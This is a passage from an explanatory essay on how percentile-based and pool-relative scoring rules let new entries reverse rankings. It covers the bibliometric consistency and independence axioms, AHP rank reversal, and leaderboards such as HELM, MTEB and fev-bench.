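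A small error remains, since a total of 76 for 40 papers is 1.90 per paper instead of 1.91. This happens because each paper makes up 2.5% of the set and the counting rule leaves the top 1% class empty. Schreiber therefore also proposed fractional scoring, which splits a paper between classes. The best of the 40 papers covers the top 2.5% of the distribution, with 1 percentage point in the top class and 1.5 in the next, so it scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4. This score is then averaged with that of the paper tied with it. The total becomes 76.4, which is exactly 40 × 1.91.

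Waltman and Schreiber (2012), in *On the calculation of percentile-based bibliometric indicators*, gave the method its general form. All papers with the same number of citations together cover one stretch of the distribution, from the share of papers with fewer citations to the share with as many or fewer. Their common score is

score = sum over classes of (class weight × share of the stretch that lies in the class).

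They illustrate this with a field of 105 papers, of which 90 have no citations, ten have 10 and five have 20. If the ten tied papers count as top-10% papers, the top 10% contains 14.29% of the field. If they don't, it contains only 4.76%. Fractional scoring counts each tied paper as 0.55, which brings the share to exactly 10%, since (5 + 10 × 0.55)/105 = 0.10.

The stretches cover the whole distribution from 0 to 100% without gaps or overlaps, so each class receives exactly the share of papers its definition prescribes. The field's average therefore has the correct value however the citations are distributed, which is 1.91 with the six classes.

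An older method at Leiden University also produced exactly 10%, by counting every paper at or above a citation threshold and rescaling the result to make the field's total correct. Waltman and Schreiber consider a research group in the 105-paper field with one paper at 20 citations and nine uncited ones. Under the Leiden method, 7% of the group's papers count as top-10% papers. But if two papers by other people go from 10 citations to 11, the threshold moves and the group's figure rises to 15%. Fractional scoring gives 10% in both cases.

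Bornmann and colleagues note that a split paper no longer has a definite class, which rules out statistical methods that need a yes or no for every paper, such as logistic regression. They also list other ways to handle ambiguous papers, such as leaving them out or breaking ties by the number of pages or the standing of the journal. Leaving papers out can discard the paper under evaluation, and breaking ties this way brings in information unrelated to how often others cited the paper. Bornmann and colleagues considered none of the options fully satisfactory.

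### The reversals that remain

In Schreiber's second example, only one change of order among H, M and L remains when the weights are averaged. At first, L's seven papers have a weight of 1 each and M's four papers have a weight of 2 each, so M leads L by 8 to 7. Later, the weights rise to 2 for L's papers and 3 for M's, so L leads M by 14 to 12.

Ties cannot explain this. After N's first uncited paper, the set has 16 papers, with L's covering 6.25% to 50% and M's covering 50% to 75%. After N's seventeenth, the set has 32 papers, with L's covering 53.1% to 75% and M's covering 75% to 87.5%. In both cases, no group of tied papers from L or M crosses a class border, so fractional scoring gives the same scores.

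Schreiber attributes the change to the nonlinearity of the weights, whose ratio shifts from 1:2 to 2:3. That is only part of the explanation, because each paper gained one point and L has more papers, so L's total rose more. Plain percentiles, which have no classes, produce the same reversal when they are added up. Under Hazen's rule, M leads by 250 to 197 in the set of 16, and L leads by 448 to 325 in the set of 32. An average per paper would keep M ahead in any reference set, since each of M's papers has more citations than each of L's. This reversal therefore depends on adding up unequal numbers of papers, which cannot happen on a leaderboard where every model has a result on every task.

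Isolating the effect of the classes requires two sides with equal numbers of papers. *Percentile rank scores are congruous indicators of relative performance, or aren't they?* (Rousseau, 2011) gives an example with two groups of ten, in which one additional uncited article overturns a lead of 5.5 to 5.4. The example has no ties, and its ten classes have equal widths and equally spaced weights, so the reversal comes from the jump in weight at the class borders. A paper's weight is constant within a class, so when all papers move up slightly, only those just below a border gain anything.

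Fractional scoring makes the step between classes more gradual but doesn't remove it. In a small set, a paper crossing a border is split between two classes for a while, but once across, it has still gained a full step, while a paper in the middle of a class has not.

### How much a large reference set helps

Leydesdorff (2012) replied to Schreiber's proposals in *Accounting for the Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Percentile Ranks*. He found the treatment of ties convincing but fractional scoring needlessly complex. In his view, fractional scoring mixed up an analytical question, which percentile a paper has, with a normative one, how much each percentile should count. The best of eight papers has a percentile of 87.5 if only the papers below it are counted, or 100 if the paper itself is included. Leydesdorff treated this interval as an uncertainty and took its midpoint, 93.75, which falls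 in the class with weight 4. Fractional scoring gives 4.28, which rounds to the same weight. The uncertainty equals 1/*N* for a set of *N* papers, so it shrinks toward zero as the set grows.

Schreiber (2012), in *Uncertainties and Ambiguities in Percentiles and how to Avoid Them*, answered with an example of five documents divided into a bottom half and a top half. The third document covers the range from 40% to 60%, so the border between the two classes runs through its middle. The top half contains either 40% or 60% of the documents, depending on which class the third document is assigned to. Fractional scoring assigns half of the document to each class. The same ambiguity affects the 51st of 101 papers and the 500th of 999, but in these larger sets one paper changes the top half's share far less.

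Each of them is right for sets of a different size. A single untied paper near a border hardly matters among several thousand papers, but it can decide the result in a set of five. Many leaderboards are closer to the smaller size.

Schreiber conceded that if the reference set is an entire field, small changes are "extremely unlikely" to affect a ranking. He also thought some dependence on the reference set was desirable, because fields with different citation habits may call for different relative weights. But he found it odd that a series of tiny changes should reorder people so often, and he proposed aiming for strict independence, which means that a third scientist's progress does not change the order of two others.

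Large reference sets are less reassuring when papers tie. Waltman and Schreiber examined articles from 1999 in seven fields and found that between 0.4% and 3.6% of them had exactly the number of citations at the top-10% threshold. The share was highest in mathematics, where the threshold was only five citations and about 460 of 12,680 papers had exactly that many. Depending on the rule for ties, either 9.6% or 13.1% of mathematics papers belonged to the top 10%. In biochemistry and molecular biology, 90.0% of papers were below the threshold, so a small change in the database could have decided the class of roughly 170 papers at once. Tied groups cross a class border less often in a larger reference set, but more papers cross together when they do. Averaged weights or fractional scoring solve the part of the problem caused by ties, which is most of it in a large field.

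### A last-place model reverses two others

A leaderboard with few models has no such protection. Suppose five models compete on two tasks, with these results from best to worst:

- Task 1: A, C, B, D, E
- Task 2: C, D, B, A, E

A model gets a weight of 2 on a task if the number of models it beats is at least half the size of the pool, and a weight of 1 otherwise. The pool includes the model itself. Then a sixth model, F, joins and finishes last on both tasks.

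| | A beats | B beats | A's class score | B's class score | A's mean win rate | B's mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 4 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Six models | 5 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 70% | 60% |

Adding F gives A and B one extra win each on both tasks. A's score doesn't change because A is already in the top class on task 1 and is still too far below the border on task 2. B was just below the border on both tasks, so each extra win moves it up a class. B now leads 4 to 3, although A still has the higher mean win rate.

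In bibliometric terms, the six results on a task are six papers with no ties, and both models have the same number of papers. So neither ties nor unequal output can have caused the rank reversal.

Under fractional scoring, the reversal takes two added last-place models instead of the one needed under the simple rule. Without E, A leads B by 3 to 2 under the fractional rule as well. Adding E brings the pool to five models. Each of B's results then covers the range from 40% to 60% and scores 1.5, so A and B tie at 3. Adding F puts B ahead by 4 to 3.

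In a pool without ties, a newcomer that finishes last can lift at most one model across a given border on each task. Suppose the old pool has *n* models, a given model beats *k* of them, and the border is the fraction *b*. The model crosses if *k*/*n* is below *b* and (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is not. So *k* must be at least *bn* − (1 − *b*) but less than *bn*, and at most one whole number lies in that range. With a border at one half, the range contains a whole number only when *n* is odd, so if successive newcomers all finish last, only every second one lifts a model across that border.

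Class scores therefore change less often than win rates, but by larger amounts. On a leaderboard of 21 models, one extra win changes a model's win rate on that task by a twentieth of its range. With two classes, moving from one class to the other changes the class score by the entire range. A model that beats another on every task still cannot rank below it, but it is no longer guaranteed to rank above it, because the two can tie if they share a class on each task.

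Most leaderboards are also too small for the six-class scheme. Bornmann and colleagues calculate that it needs at least 101 papers without ties, since otherwise the set has no top 1%. On fev-bench, which has 21 models, even a model that won every task would beat only 20/21 of the pool, or 95.2%, so it would never receive the highest weight under the original rule. GIFT-Eval, with 128 entries, would be large enough.

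Neither leaderboard ranks models by percentile class, and HELM Lite doesn't either. The two-task case is therefore hypothetical for them, but it would apply to any leaderboard that ranked models by how often they finish in the top half or top 10% of the pool. If a leaderboard instead counted finishes in a fixed number of places, such as the top three, a newcomer that finished last couldn't change the order, though a strong one could still push a model out of third place.

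## Which consistency axioms did scientometrics propose, and what does each forbid?

Schreiber and Leydesdorff argued about percentile indicators mostly through examples of formulas giving odd results. Other researchers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science, proposed axioms that any sound indicator should satisfy and worked out which indicators satisfy them. Two of these axioms matter for leaderboards. Consistency requires two units to keep their relative order when both improve equally. Strict independence requires the order of two units to stay the same when a third changes. A scoring rule can satisfy either axiom without the other, and only strict independence rules out rank reversals.

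### Consistency

The main target of the consistency axiom was the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005 as a single number for a scientist's impact. A scientist has an h-index of *h* if *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each and none of the others has more than *h*. Waltman and van Eck (2011), in *The inconsistency of the h-index*, require that two scientists keep their order if they achieve "the same absolute performance improvement". In their counterexample, two scientists start with seven papers each and then write two more together:

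| | Scientist X | Scientist Y |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of the first seven papers | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3 |
| h-index | 5 | 4 |
| Citations of the two joint papers | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| New h-index | 5 | 6 |

(One sentence in the paper gives the joint papers six citations each instead of eight, but the result is the same.) An h-index of 6 requires six papers with at least six citations each. Y already had four, so the joint papers bring Y to six. X had none, because none of X's earlier papers had more than five citations. How much a new paper raises an author's h-index therefore depends on the author's other papers.

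Waltman and van Eck (2009), in *A Taxonomy of Bibliometric Performance Indicators Based on the Property of Consistency*, had already put the axiom into a formula. Write *f* for the indicator and *A* + *C* for record *A* with the papers of record *C* added to it. An indicator of total impact is consistent if, for all records *A*, *B* and *C*,

*f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B*) exactly when *f*(*A* + *C*) ≥ *f*(*B* + *C*).

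Averages need a different test, because adding the same papers changes the average of a small set more than that of a large one. In an example from the 2011 paper, one journal has five papers with six citations each and another has 20 papers with five each. If both publish five more papers that are never cited, their averages fall from 6 and 5 to 3 and 4, so the second journal now ranks higher. Waltman and van Eck consider this change of order legitimate. In *Towards a new crown indicator* (2010), Waltman, van Eck and colleagues apply the axiom to averages only if the two sets have the same number of papers.

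They used this version against the main indicator of their own institute at Leiden University. For more than a decade, the institute had divided a research group's total citations by the total expected from field averages. Suppose one group has a single paper with 3 citations where 1 is expected, and another has a single paper with 12 where 6 are expected. The first group scores 3 and the second 2. If each group adds an uncited paper with 2 expected citations, the scores become 3/3 = 1 and 12/8 = 1.5, which reverses their order. The institute planned to switch to the mean of each paper's ratio of actual to expected citations, which preserves the order, with scores of 3 and 2 before the addition and 1.5 and 1 after it. Waltman and colleagues also proved that this mean is the only consistent indicator that, within a single field, equals a group's mean citations divided by the field's mean.

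On a leaderboard, the equal addition is a new task on which both models get the same score. All models normally take the same tasks, so the version of the axiom for sets of equal size applies. For example, adding a task that neither A nor B can solve should not change which of them ranks higher.

A leaderboard that sorts models by their median raw score can break this rule. Suppose A scores 0, 6 and 6 on three tasks, and B scores 5, 5 and 9. A leads with a median of 6 to B's 5. If both score 0 on a fourth task, B takes the lead, because A's median falls to 3 (the midpoint of its two middle scores) while B's stays at 5. If both also score 0 on a fifth task, A's median falls to 0, since three of its five scores are now 0, and B's is still 5.

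Equal progress could also mean equal gains on existing tasks, which the formula does not cover. Rousseau and Ye (2012), in *Basic independence axioms for the publication-citation system*, point out that a scientist's record grows in small steps, either by a new uncited paper or by one more citation to an existing paper. They require that two scientists keep their order when both records grow by the same kind of step. Of the seven indicators they examined, only the number of papers and the number of citations met this requirement.

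On a leaderboard, a mean raw score would pass the corresponding test, since one more point on any task raises the mean by the same amount. One extra point may lift one model past three rivals and another past none, so a mean win rate would fail. But this requirement seems too strict for leaderboards because it presupposes that a point is worth the same on every task and at every level. Many leaderboard designers use win rates because they doubt that. Rousseau and Ye also offer a weaker version, in which two papers with the same number of citations each gain one. Win rates pass the equivalent of this version if two models with the same score on a task both improve to the same higher score.

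### Congruous indicators

A percentile depends on the reference set, and the formal definition of consistency leaves no room for a reference set that changes. Waltman and colleagues describe each paper by two numbers, its citations and the number expected for its field, and the expected number stays fixed when they add a paper. Rousseau wanted a definition that did not use expected numbers at all, and introduced the term *congruous*. Take two sets with equally many documents and add the same document to both. An indicator of average performance is

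- *strictly congruous* if the first set has the higher score after the addition exactly when it had the higher score before
- *congruous* if a set that was ahead does not fall behind, although the other may draw level.

For indicators of total performance, Rousseau defines only the strict version, and the two sets may differ in size.

Percentile indicators seem to pass if adding a paper leaves the weights of the existing papers unchanged. If a set of *N* papers with a mean weight of *R* gains a paper with weight *x*, its new mean is (*N* × *R* + *x*)/(*N* + 1). When two sets have the same *N* and gain the same *x*, the one with the higher mean stays ahead. Sums of weights also keep their order, since both totals rise by *x*.

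The proof assumes that the other papers keep their weights. In Rousseau's example with ten classes, the uncited article joins the reference set as well as both groups, so the set grows from 99 articles to 100. This moves the class borders down by one citation. Nine of the second group's ten articles were just below a border and rise a class, while none of the first group's articles rise. This puts the second group ahead, by 5.82 to 5.09.

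Rousseau called the example purely theoretical and revised the definition to require that the added document already belong to both reference sets. Percentile indicators satisfy the revised definition. In the journal version, *Basic properties of both percentile rank scores and the I3 indicator* (2012), Rousseau described congruousness as very similar to consistency and independence, "yet slightly different". According to a passage that Schreiber quotes from this version, a new article changes the reference set and with it "each element's percentile and all class borders", so it is always possible to construct a case in which I3 is inconsistent.

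The repair makes the theorem true, but it excludes the case that causes the problem, in which a scientist's new paper also enters the field's reference set. New papers usually do enter it, so each one adds to its author's results and is also one of the papers against which everyone else's are ranked.

On a leaderboard, adding a task is separate from adding a model. A new task gives every model one more result and has its own reference set, so percentiles on the old tasks don't change. A new model adds a competitor on every task but gives the existing models no new results. Percentile scores on separate tasks therefore satisfy consistency without modification as long as the pool of models stays fixed, and a different axiom is needed for changes to the pool.

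### Strict independence

Schreiber found that consistency covered only some of the odd behaviour in his examples. In one constructed sequence, two scientists each gained an uncited paper on 15 occasions, and their order changed on four of those occasions, which violates consistency. In many other cases, the order of two scientists changed when only a third scientist's record did, which consistency does not cover. Schreiber therefore proposed strict independence, which requires the order of two scientists to stay the same "if a third scientist achieves a performance improvement".

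This wording covers changes in a third scientist's record, but not the addition of a new scientist. For leaderboards, the natural extension is that adding or removing a model must never change the order of two others, which is equivalent to forbidding rank reversal.

The extended version implies the original one, because a third model's improvement amounts to deleting its old row and adding a new one. The reverse does not hold. For example, suppose a leaderboard sorts models by mean raw score when the number of models is even and by median when it is odd. One model's improvement could never change the order of two others, but adding a model could. Real leaderboards don't use such a rule, and win rates violate both versions.

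Schreiber notes that the h-index trivially satisfies strict independence, because it uses only a scientist's own papers and their citations. The h-index, the standard example of an inconsistent indicator, therefore does not have the problem that affects percentiles.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Strict independence resembles an older condition from voting theory, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), which the economist Kenneth Arrow used in his impossibility theorem. IIA requires that the collective order of two candidates depend only on how each voter orders those two. If tasks are the voters, the order of A and B may depend only on which is ahead on each task.

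IIA is more demanding than strict independence in one respect, because it forbids the size of a win from affecting the order. Suppose A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tasks, and B scores 60 on each. A has the higher mean, 63.3 to 60. If A's first score drops to 70, A still wins the first task and loses the other two, but its mean falls to 56.7 and B takes the lead. Ranking by mean raw score therefore violates IIA, even though a third model can never affect the order of A and B.

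IIA is also weaker in another respect. Arrow stated it for two elections with the same candidates, some of whom the voters rank differently, so strictly speaking it does not restrict what happens when a candidate joins or leaves. It does imply Schreiber's original version, because A and B remain in the same order on every task when a third model improves, and IIA then requires their overall order to remain the same. Extending IIA to added models requires the further assumption that the order of two models on each task determines their overall order in the same way in every pool.

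One rule that meets all these conditions ranks A above B if A beats B on more tasks than B beats A. But this rule can place A above B, B above C and C above A, so it does not always yield a ranking.

### Adding up fixed scores

Marchant (2008), in *Score-based bibliometric rankings of authors*, started with a list of axioms and asked which rankings satisfy them. The answer concerns *scoring rules*, which give each paper a fixed score and rank authors by the sum. The score may depend on the journal, the number of citations and the number of co-authors. Counting papers, counting citations and counting papers with at least 50 citations are all scoring rules.

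Marchant considers rankings that place all possible publication records in one order, don't treat all authors as equal, and never rank an author with a single paper lower because it has more citations. Two further axioms single out the scoring rules:

- *Independence*: author *f* ranks at least as high as author *g* exactly when this is still true after both have added an identical paper. This is Waltman and van Eck's consistency under another name.
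- *Archimedeanness*: if *f* ranks above *g*, then enough repetitions of that advantage can outweigh any disadvantage. Formally, for any two other records *e* and *h*, there is a number *n* such that *e* plus *n* copies of *f* ranks at least as high as *h* plus *n* copies of *g*.

The theorem is that such a ranking satisfies both axioms if and only if it is a scoring rule.

The second axiom excludes rankings in which some advantages are infinitely large. One such ranking compares authors by their most cited papers and considers less cited ones only to break ties, so a single paper with 11 citations outranks any number of papers with 10. This ranking satisfies independence, but fixed scores cannot reproduce it, because enough papers with 10 citations would always add up to more than one paper with 11.

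Marchant's proof uses a standard result from measurement theory. Together, the axioms guarantee that each record *f* can be given a number φ(*f*) so that a higher number means a higher rank and φ(*f* + *g*) = φ(*f*) + φ(*g*). Every record is a sum of single papers, so its number is the sum of those papers' numbers, which are the papers' scores.

Bouyssou and Marchant (2011), in *Ranking scientists and departments in a consistent manner*, add a reason to accept independence, starting from a property they find even more compelling. If each scientist in one department ranks at least as high as their counterpart in another department of the same size, and at least one ranks higher, the first department should rank higher too. The h-index can violate this when it ranks both scientists and departments. In an example by Waltman and van Eck, two scientists each have seven papers with nine citations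 per paper, and two others each have six papers with ten citations per paper. The first two scientists each have an h-index of 7 and the other two have 6, but the first pair has a combined h-index of 9 and the second pair has 10.

Independence follows if we also assume that a department's rank depends only on its combined list of papers, whoever wrote them. If independence failed, some *f* would rank at least as high as some *g*, but *g* + *h* would rank above *f* + *h*. A department consisting of *f* and *g* + *h* should then rank above one consisting of *g* and *f* + *h*, because it is at least as good in one position and better in the other. But the two departments have the same papers, so they should rank equally. Bouyssou and Marchant are less sure of the assumption about combined lists, since an evaluator might prefer a department whose output is evenly spread, but they found that nearly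 all published department rankings rely on it.

On a leaderboard, the scores become fixed functions, possibly a different one for each task. Model A's total is

*S*(A) = *u*₁(*a*₁) + *u*₂(*a*₂) + … + *u*ₙ(*a*ₙ),

where *a*ₜ is A's raw score on task *t* and *u*ₜ converts it to points without reference to the pool. Such totals satisfy both axioms:

- *Consistency*: if A and B get the same raw score on a new task, both totals rise by the same number of points, so the difference between them does not change.
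- *Strict independence*: the difference *S*(A) − *S*(B) contains only the results of A and B, so adding, removing or improving a third model leaves it unchanged.

Dividing by the number of tasks doesn't change the models' order if every model has taken every task. The mean raw score is the case in which every *u*ₜ leaves the score unchanged.

Marchant's theorem does not rule out other options for leaderboards. It applies to rankings of all possible records, including records with twenty papers from one journal and none from another, whereas a model has exactly one result per task. Its setting also excludes reference sets, so the relative order of two records does not depend on which other records exist, and strict independence holds before any axiom is imposed. Mean win rate fits the theorem within a fixed pool of models, where a given raw score on a task always earns the same number of points,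 but adding a model changes those points.

### Which rules satisfy which axiom?

Mean win rate satisfies consistency. If A and B get the same score on a new task, they tie with each other and have the same result against every other model, so they have the same win rate on that task, and averaging it in cannot change their order. Min-max scores, z-scores and percentile classes also satisfy consistency, because they give equal points to equal raw scores on a task. None of these four rules satisfies strict independence.

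| Rule | Consistency: is the order safe from a new task with equal scores? | Strict independence: is the order safe from a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean raw score | Yes | Yes |
| Share of tasks with a raw score above a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Median raw score | No | Yes |
| Mean win rate, average rank, Borda count | Yes | No |
| Mean min-max score or z-score | Yes | No |
| Mean weight of percentile classes | Yes | No |
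| Median win rate | No | No |

Median win rate has both defects. If A and B are the only models and A beats B on two tasks out of three, A's median is 1 and B's is 0. If nine more models join, A could have win rates of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three tasks, and B could have 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. A still beats B on the same two tasks, but B now has the higher median, 0.5 to A's 0.2.

Consistency alone therefore does not prevent rank reversals. The rule in the five-task example satisfies consistency in every fixed pool, yet B overtook A when C joined. A developer could add any number of tasks on which A and B score equally without discovering the problem.

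The indicator that Leiden adopted for its consistency has the same weakness. Suppose two research groups each have one paper in each of two fields, and the mean in both fields is 10 citations. The first group's papers have 20 and 10 citations, so its mean ratio is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The second group's have 10 and 18, so its mean ratio is (1 + 1.8)/2 = 1.4. Then a paper by someone else in the first field gets enough citations to double that field's mean to 20. The first group now scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the second scores (0.5 + 1.8)/2 = 1.15, so the second group leads. A leaderboard that divided each raw score by the pool's average on the task would behave the same way.

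Waltman and van Eck recommend replacing the h-index with the number of highly cited papers. This number satisfies both axioms if "highly cited" means at least 50 citations. But if it means the top 10% of the field, a paper can drop out of the group when another scientist's work gains citations, which violates strict independence.

### Can a reversal be legitimate?

Schreiber accepted some violations of strict independence. He allowed that two scientists might rank in one order in one field and in the opposite order in another, even if their citation records were the same in both. But adding a model to a leaderboard is different from changing fields, because the tasks, questions and metrics stay the same.

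Decision analysts had a similar dispute from the 1980s on, over Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, started it with a case in which a copy of an existing option reversed the order of others. A small example shows how this happens when scores are shares of the total:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Average share before the copy | Average share after the copy |
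|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Option B | 9 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 2 | – | 0.32 |

The copy raises the total from 10 to 19 on the first criterion, where B is strong, but only from 10 to 12 on the second. So B's advantage on the first criterion shrinks by almost half, while A's advantage on the second shrinks by a sixth. Under win rates, by contrast, adding a slightly weaker version of B would help B.

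The method can also violate the equivalent of consistency. According to *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004), Finan and Hurley found in 2002 that removing a criterion on which all options are equal can change their order. The paper traces both kinds of reversal to a missing link between how the method normalises scores and how it weights criteria.

Belton and Gear proposed a different normalisation to prevent rank reversal, according to Aires and Ferreira's (2018) review, *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*. For instance, dividing by the largest value on each criterion instead of the total stops copies of existing options from causing reversals, but a new option with a record value can still change the divisor.

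Saaty and his coauthors replied that rank reversal needed no remedy. Saaty and Vargas (1984) titled their answer *The legitimacy of rank reversal*, and Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP*, discussed added and deleted options as a change in structure. On this view, a new option changes the decision itself, so there is no special reason to keep the old order. Scarcity is the usual example, since an option can lose value when many others like it become available.

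Other papers took a middle position. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* called the effect undesirable but said it did not invalidate the method, provided that users identify the situations the method suits. Millet and Saaty, in *On the relativity of relative measures*, conceded that in many cases the order should not change and that in many others a reversal is valid. They proposed guidelines for choosing between the two procedures the AHP offered by then, one that preserves the order and one that doesn't.

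*Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings* distinguishes the method's relative measurement, which compares each option with the others, from its absolute measurement, which rates each option against a standard. These closely match pool-relative and fixed-anchor scores, respectively. Under absolute measurement, a new option cannot affect the order of the others.

The argument from scarcity mostly does not apply to leaderboards. If a second model appears that is as good at translation as B, B is still just as useful to a user, though an investor may care that B has lost an advantage in the market.

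The argument from a changed context is right that a win rate measures performance against the current pool. After a newcomer arrives, B may beat its current rivals more often than A does, and in that sense the new order is correct. But the new order is not evidence that B has become the better choice. A leaderboard could follow the AHP and publish two scores, one for a model's standing in the current pool and one that newcomers cannot affect.

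The best argument for allowing reversals is that a new model's results can provide information about the tasks. Suppose A's lead depends on a task that looked hard because B failed it. If ten new models of modest ability all pass that task, A's success on it is less impressive than it seemed, and someone estimating general ability might reasonably give the task less weight.

But win rates use this information badly. A copy of a model already on the list reveals nothing new about how hard any task is, so if information about difficulty justified the reversals, adding a copy should have no effect. Yet Sikder and Pillutla's experiment on GIFT-Eval showed that near-copies are among the most effective newcomers at reordering the other models. Similarly, in the five-task example, C affects the order of A and B in the same way whether it scores 40 or 95 on the first three tasks, although the two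 results suggest very different things about how hard those tasks are.

A leaderboard can also account for task difficulty without accepting reversals at every release. It can estimate difficulty from a fixed group of models, keep the resulting weights when new models arrive, and revise them only on announced dates. Its order could still change on those dates, but not because one developer had submitted another model.

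## Which AI leaderboards score models against the current pool?

Several prominent leaderboards have ranked models by their standing in the current pool. HELM Classic and HELM Lite used mean win rate, the text embedding benchmark MTEB uses the Borda count, GIFT-Eval uses average rank, and fev-bench reports win rates. On all of these, a new model can in principle reverse the order of two others. The HELM leaderboards launched since March 2025 rank by mean raw score, which prevents such reversals, and fev-bench publishes a second score that also prevents them. Other indices publish no ranks or win rates, but their ratings or benchmark weights still depend on the pool.

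### Why HELM adopted win rates and then dropped them

HELM is a project of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). CRFM's launch post, *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022), objected that nobody compared language models on a unified standard, and promised a benchmark that the centre would keep updating. The accompanying paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), added that every model should be tested on the same scenarios (HELM's word for tasks) as far as possible. Mean win rate needs a complete table of results to work properly, but it also depends on the pool of models, which constant updates keep changing.

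When Liang and colleagues launched HELM Lite in December 2023, they chose mean win rate because a win has the same meaning whatever the metric. They warned that a model's mean win rate has no meaning in isolation and depends on the full set of models compared. That set had 31 models, including three sizes each of Llama 2 and Luminous. As shown earlier, such closely related models can have the largest effect on the order of the others.

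In March 2025, Stanford CRFM (2025) replaced mean win rate with mean score in HELM Capabilities, which ranked 22 models on five scenarios. It gave two reasons for the change: mean win rate depends on the set of models being compared, and small variations in scenario scores can invert ranks.

The old objection to averaging was that the metrics had different units. HELM Capabilities mostly avoids this problem through its choice of tasks. Four of the five scenarios measure the share of correct answers or of instructions followed. In the fifth, WildBench, AI judges mark conversations from 1 to 10, and HELM converts each mark to (mark − 1)/9. This formula has the same form as a min-max score, but it uses the fixed ends of the marking scale instead of the worst and best results in the pool, so a new model cannot change the conversion.

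The objection still partly applies, since a tenth of the judges' scale may not be worth the same as 10% more correct answers. A task with widely varying scores can also still decide the order. Gemini 2.0 Flash led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.679 to 0.674, mainly because of its high score on one mathematics test.

HELM Long Context, which followed in September 2025, shows how much the choice of rule can matter. It tested models on long documents and also ranked them by mean score. The win rates below apply HELM's old rule to the published results for all eleven models, with ties counted as half a win:

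| Model | Mean score | Place | Mean win rate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

Both of Stanford's reasons are visible in these data. On a test of finding one passage among several similar ones, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.216, Maverick 0.215 and GPT-4.1 0.214. The test had only 100 items, so these gaps are probably noise, yet each counts as a full win, the same as Palmyra X5's much larger lead of 0.040 over Gemini 2.0 Flash.

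Under the old rule, how two models rank against each other can also depend on which other models are in the pool. Maverick leads Gemini 2.0 Flash by 36 wins to 35 only because a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, falls between them on summarising novels. Without Flash Lite, each would have 31 wins. Under the mean score, Flash Lite does not affect either model's result.

Stanford CRFM kept the new rule for *HELM Arabic*, which it published in December 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. The code and leaderboards stay online, but Stanford adds no new evaluations to the leaderboards. This freezes the pools of HELM Classic and HELM Lite, so their win rates should no longer change. However, anyone who adds a model to a private copy creates a new pool.

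### MTEB and fev-bench

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, tests models that turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. *MMTEB* (2025) extended the benchmark to more than 250 languages and ranks models by Borda count. It handles ties with the tournament version of the count, which conventionally gives half a point for each tied rival. In May 2026, Gordienko and colleagues still called MTEB the most notable leaderboard to use the Borda count directly.

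MTEB also reports mean scores, and the two orders differ. These models took places 6 to 8 among twelve models on the 132 multilingual tasks:

| Model | Borda points | Place by Borda count | Mean score | Place by mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-mpnet-base | 830 | 6 | 52.0 | 8 |
| multilingual-e5-small | 784 | 7 | 55.5 | 6 |
| LaBSE | 719 | 8 | 52.1 | 7 |

Multilingual-e5-small trails multilingual-mpnet-base by 46 points. By the rule derived earlier, one newcomer can reduce a lead by at most one point for each task that the trailing model wins. So if multilingual-e5-small beats multilingual-mpnet-base on more than 46 of the 132 tasks, a single suitably placed newcomer could put it ahead. It plausibly does, since its mean score is 3.5 points higher.

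MTEB's public leaderboard is far larger, with over 300 models. Adding one model changes any other model's win rate on a task by at most about a third of a percentage point, but adjacent models in a list this long may also have very similar scores.

On fev-bench, the forecasting benchmark, Shchur and colleagues give the win rate's dependence on new models as one reason for publishing a second score. The other is that a win rate ignores the size of each win. Their *skill score* compares a model's error on each task with that of Seasonal Naive, a simple method that repeats the last season's values. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks and subtracts it from 1:

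skill score = 1 − (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

where *r*ₜ is the model's error on task *t* divided by the baseline's error. Ratios below 0.01 or above 100 count as 0.01 or 100. Within these limits, even replacing the baseline would leave the order unchanged, because every model's geometric mean would change by the same factor. No other model's result enters the formula, so a newcomer cannot reverse this order.

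The two scores agree on the top three models but not on the next three. FlowState is fourth and TabPFN-TS sixth by win rate, and they swap places by skill score. Toto-1.0 is fifth by both. Adding a model can't change the order of the others by skill score, so readers who want a stable order can sort the table by that column.

### Ratings and weights that depend on the pool

A leaderboard can depend on the pool in several ways at once. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) combines publicly reported results of 288 models on 452 benchmarks into scores for types of banking work. It compares models in pairs on each benchmark, counts the higher score as a win, and calculates Elo ratings, like those used in chess, from the results. It then rescales the ratings for each work activity to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 across models, and averages the rescaled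 ratings for the activities that matter for a given area of banking.

A new model adds contests to the records of the others, and it can also change their scores in two less obvious ways:

- *Rescaling*: The new model can change the standard deviation of the ratings for an activity. This cannot reorder models within that activity, because the same formula applies to all of them. But it changes how much a given gap counts in the average over activities, just as with z-scores.
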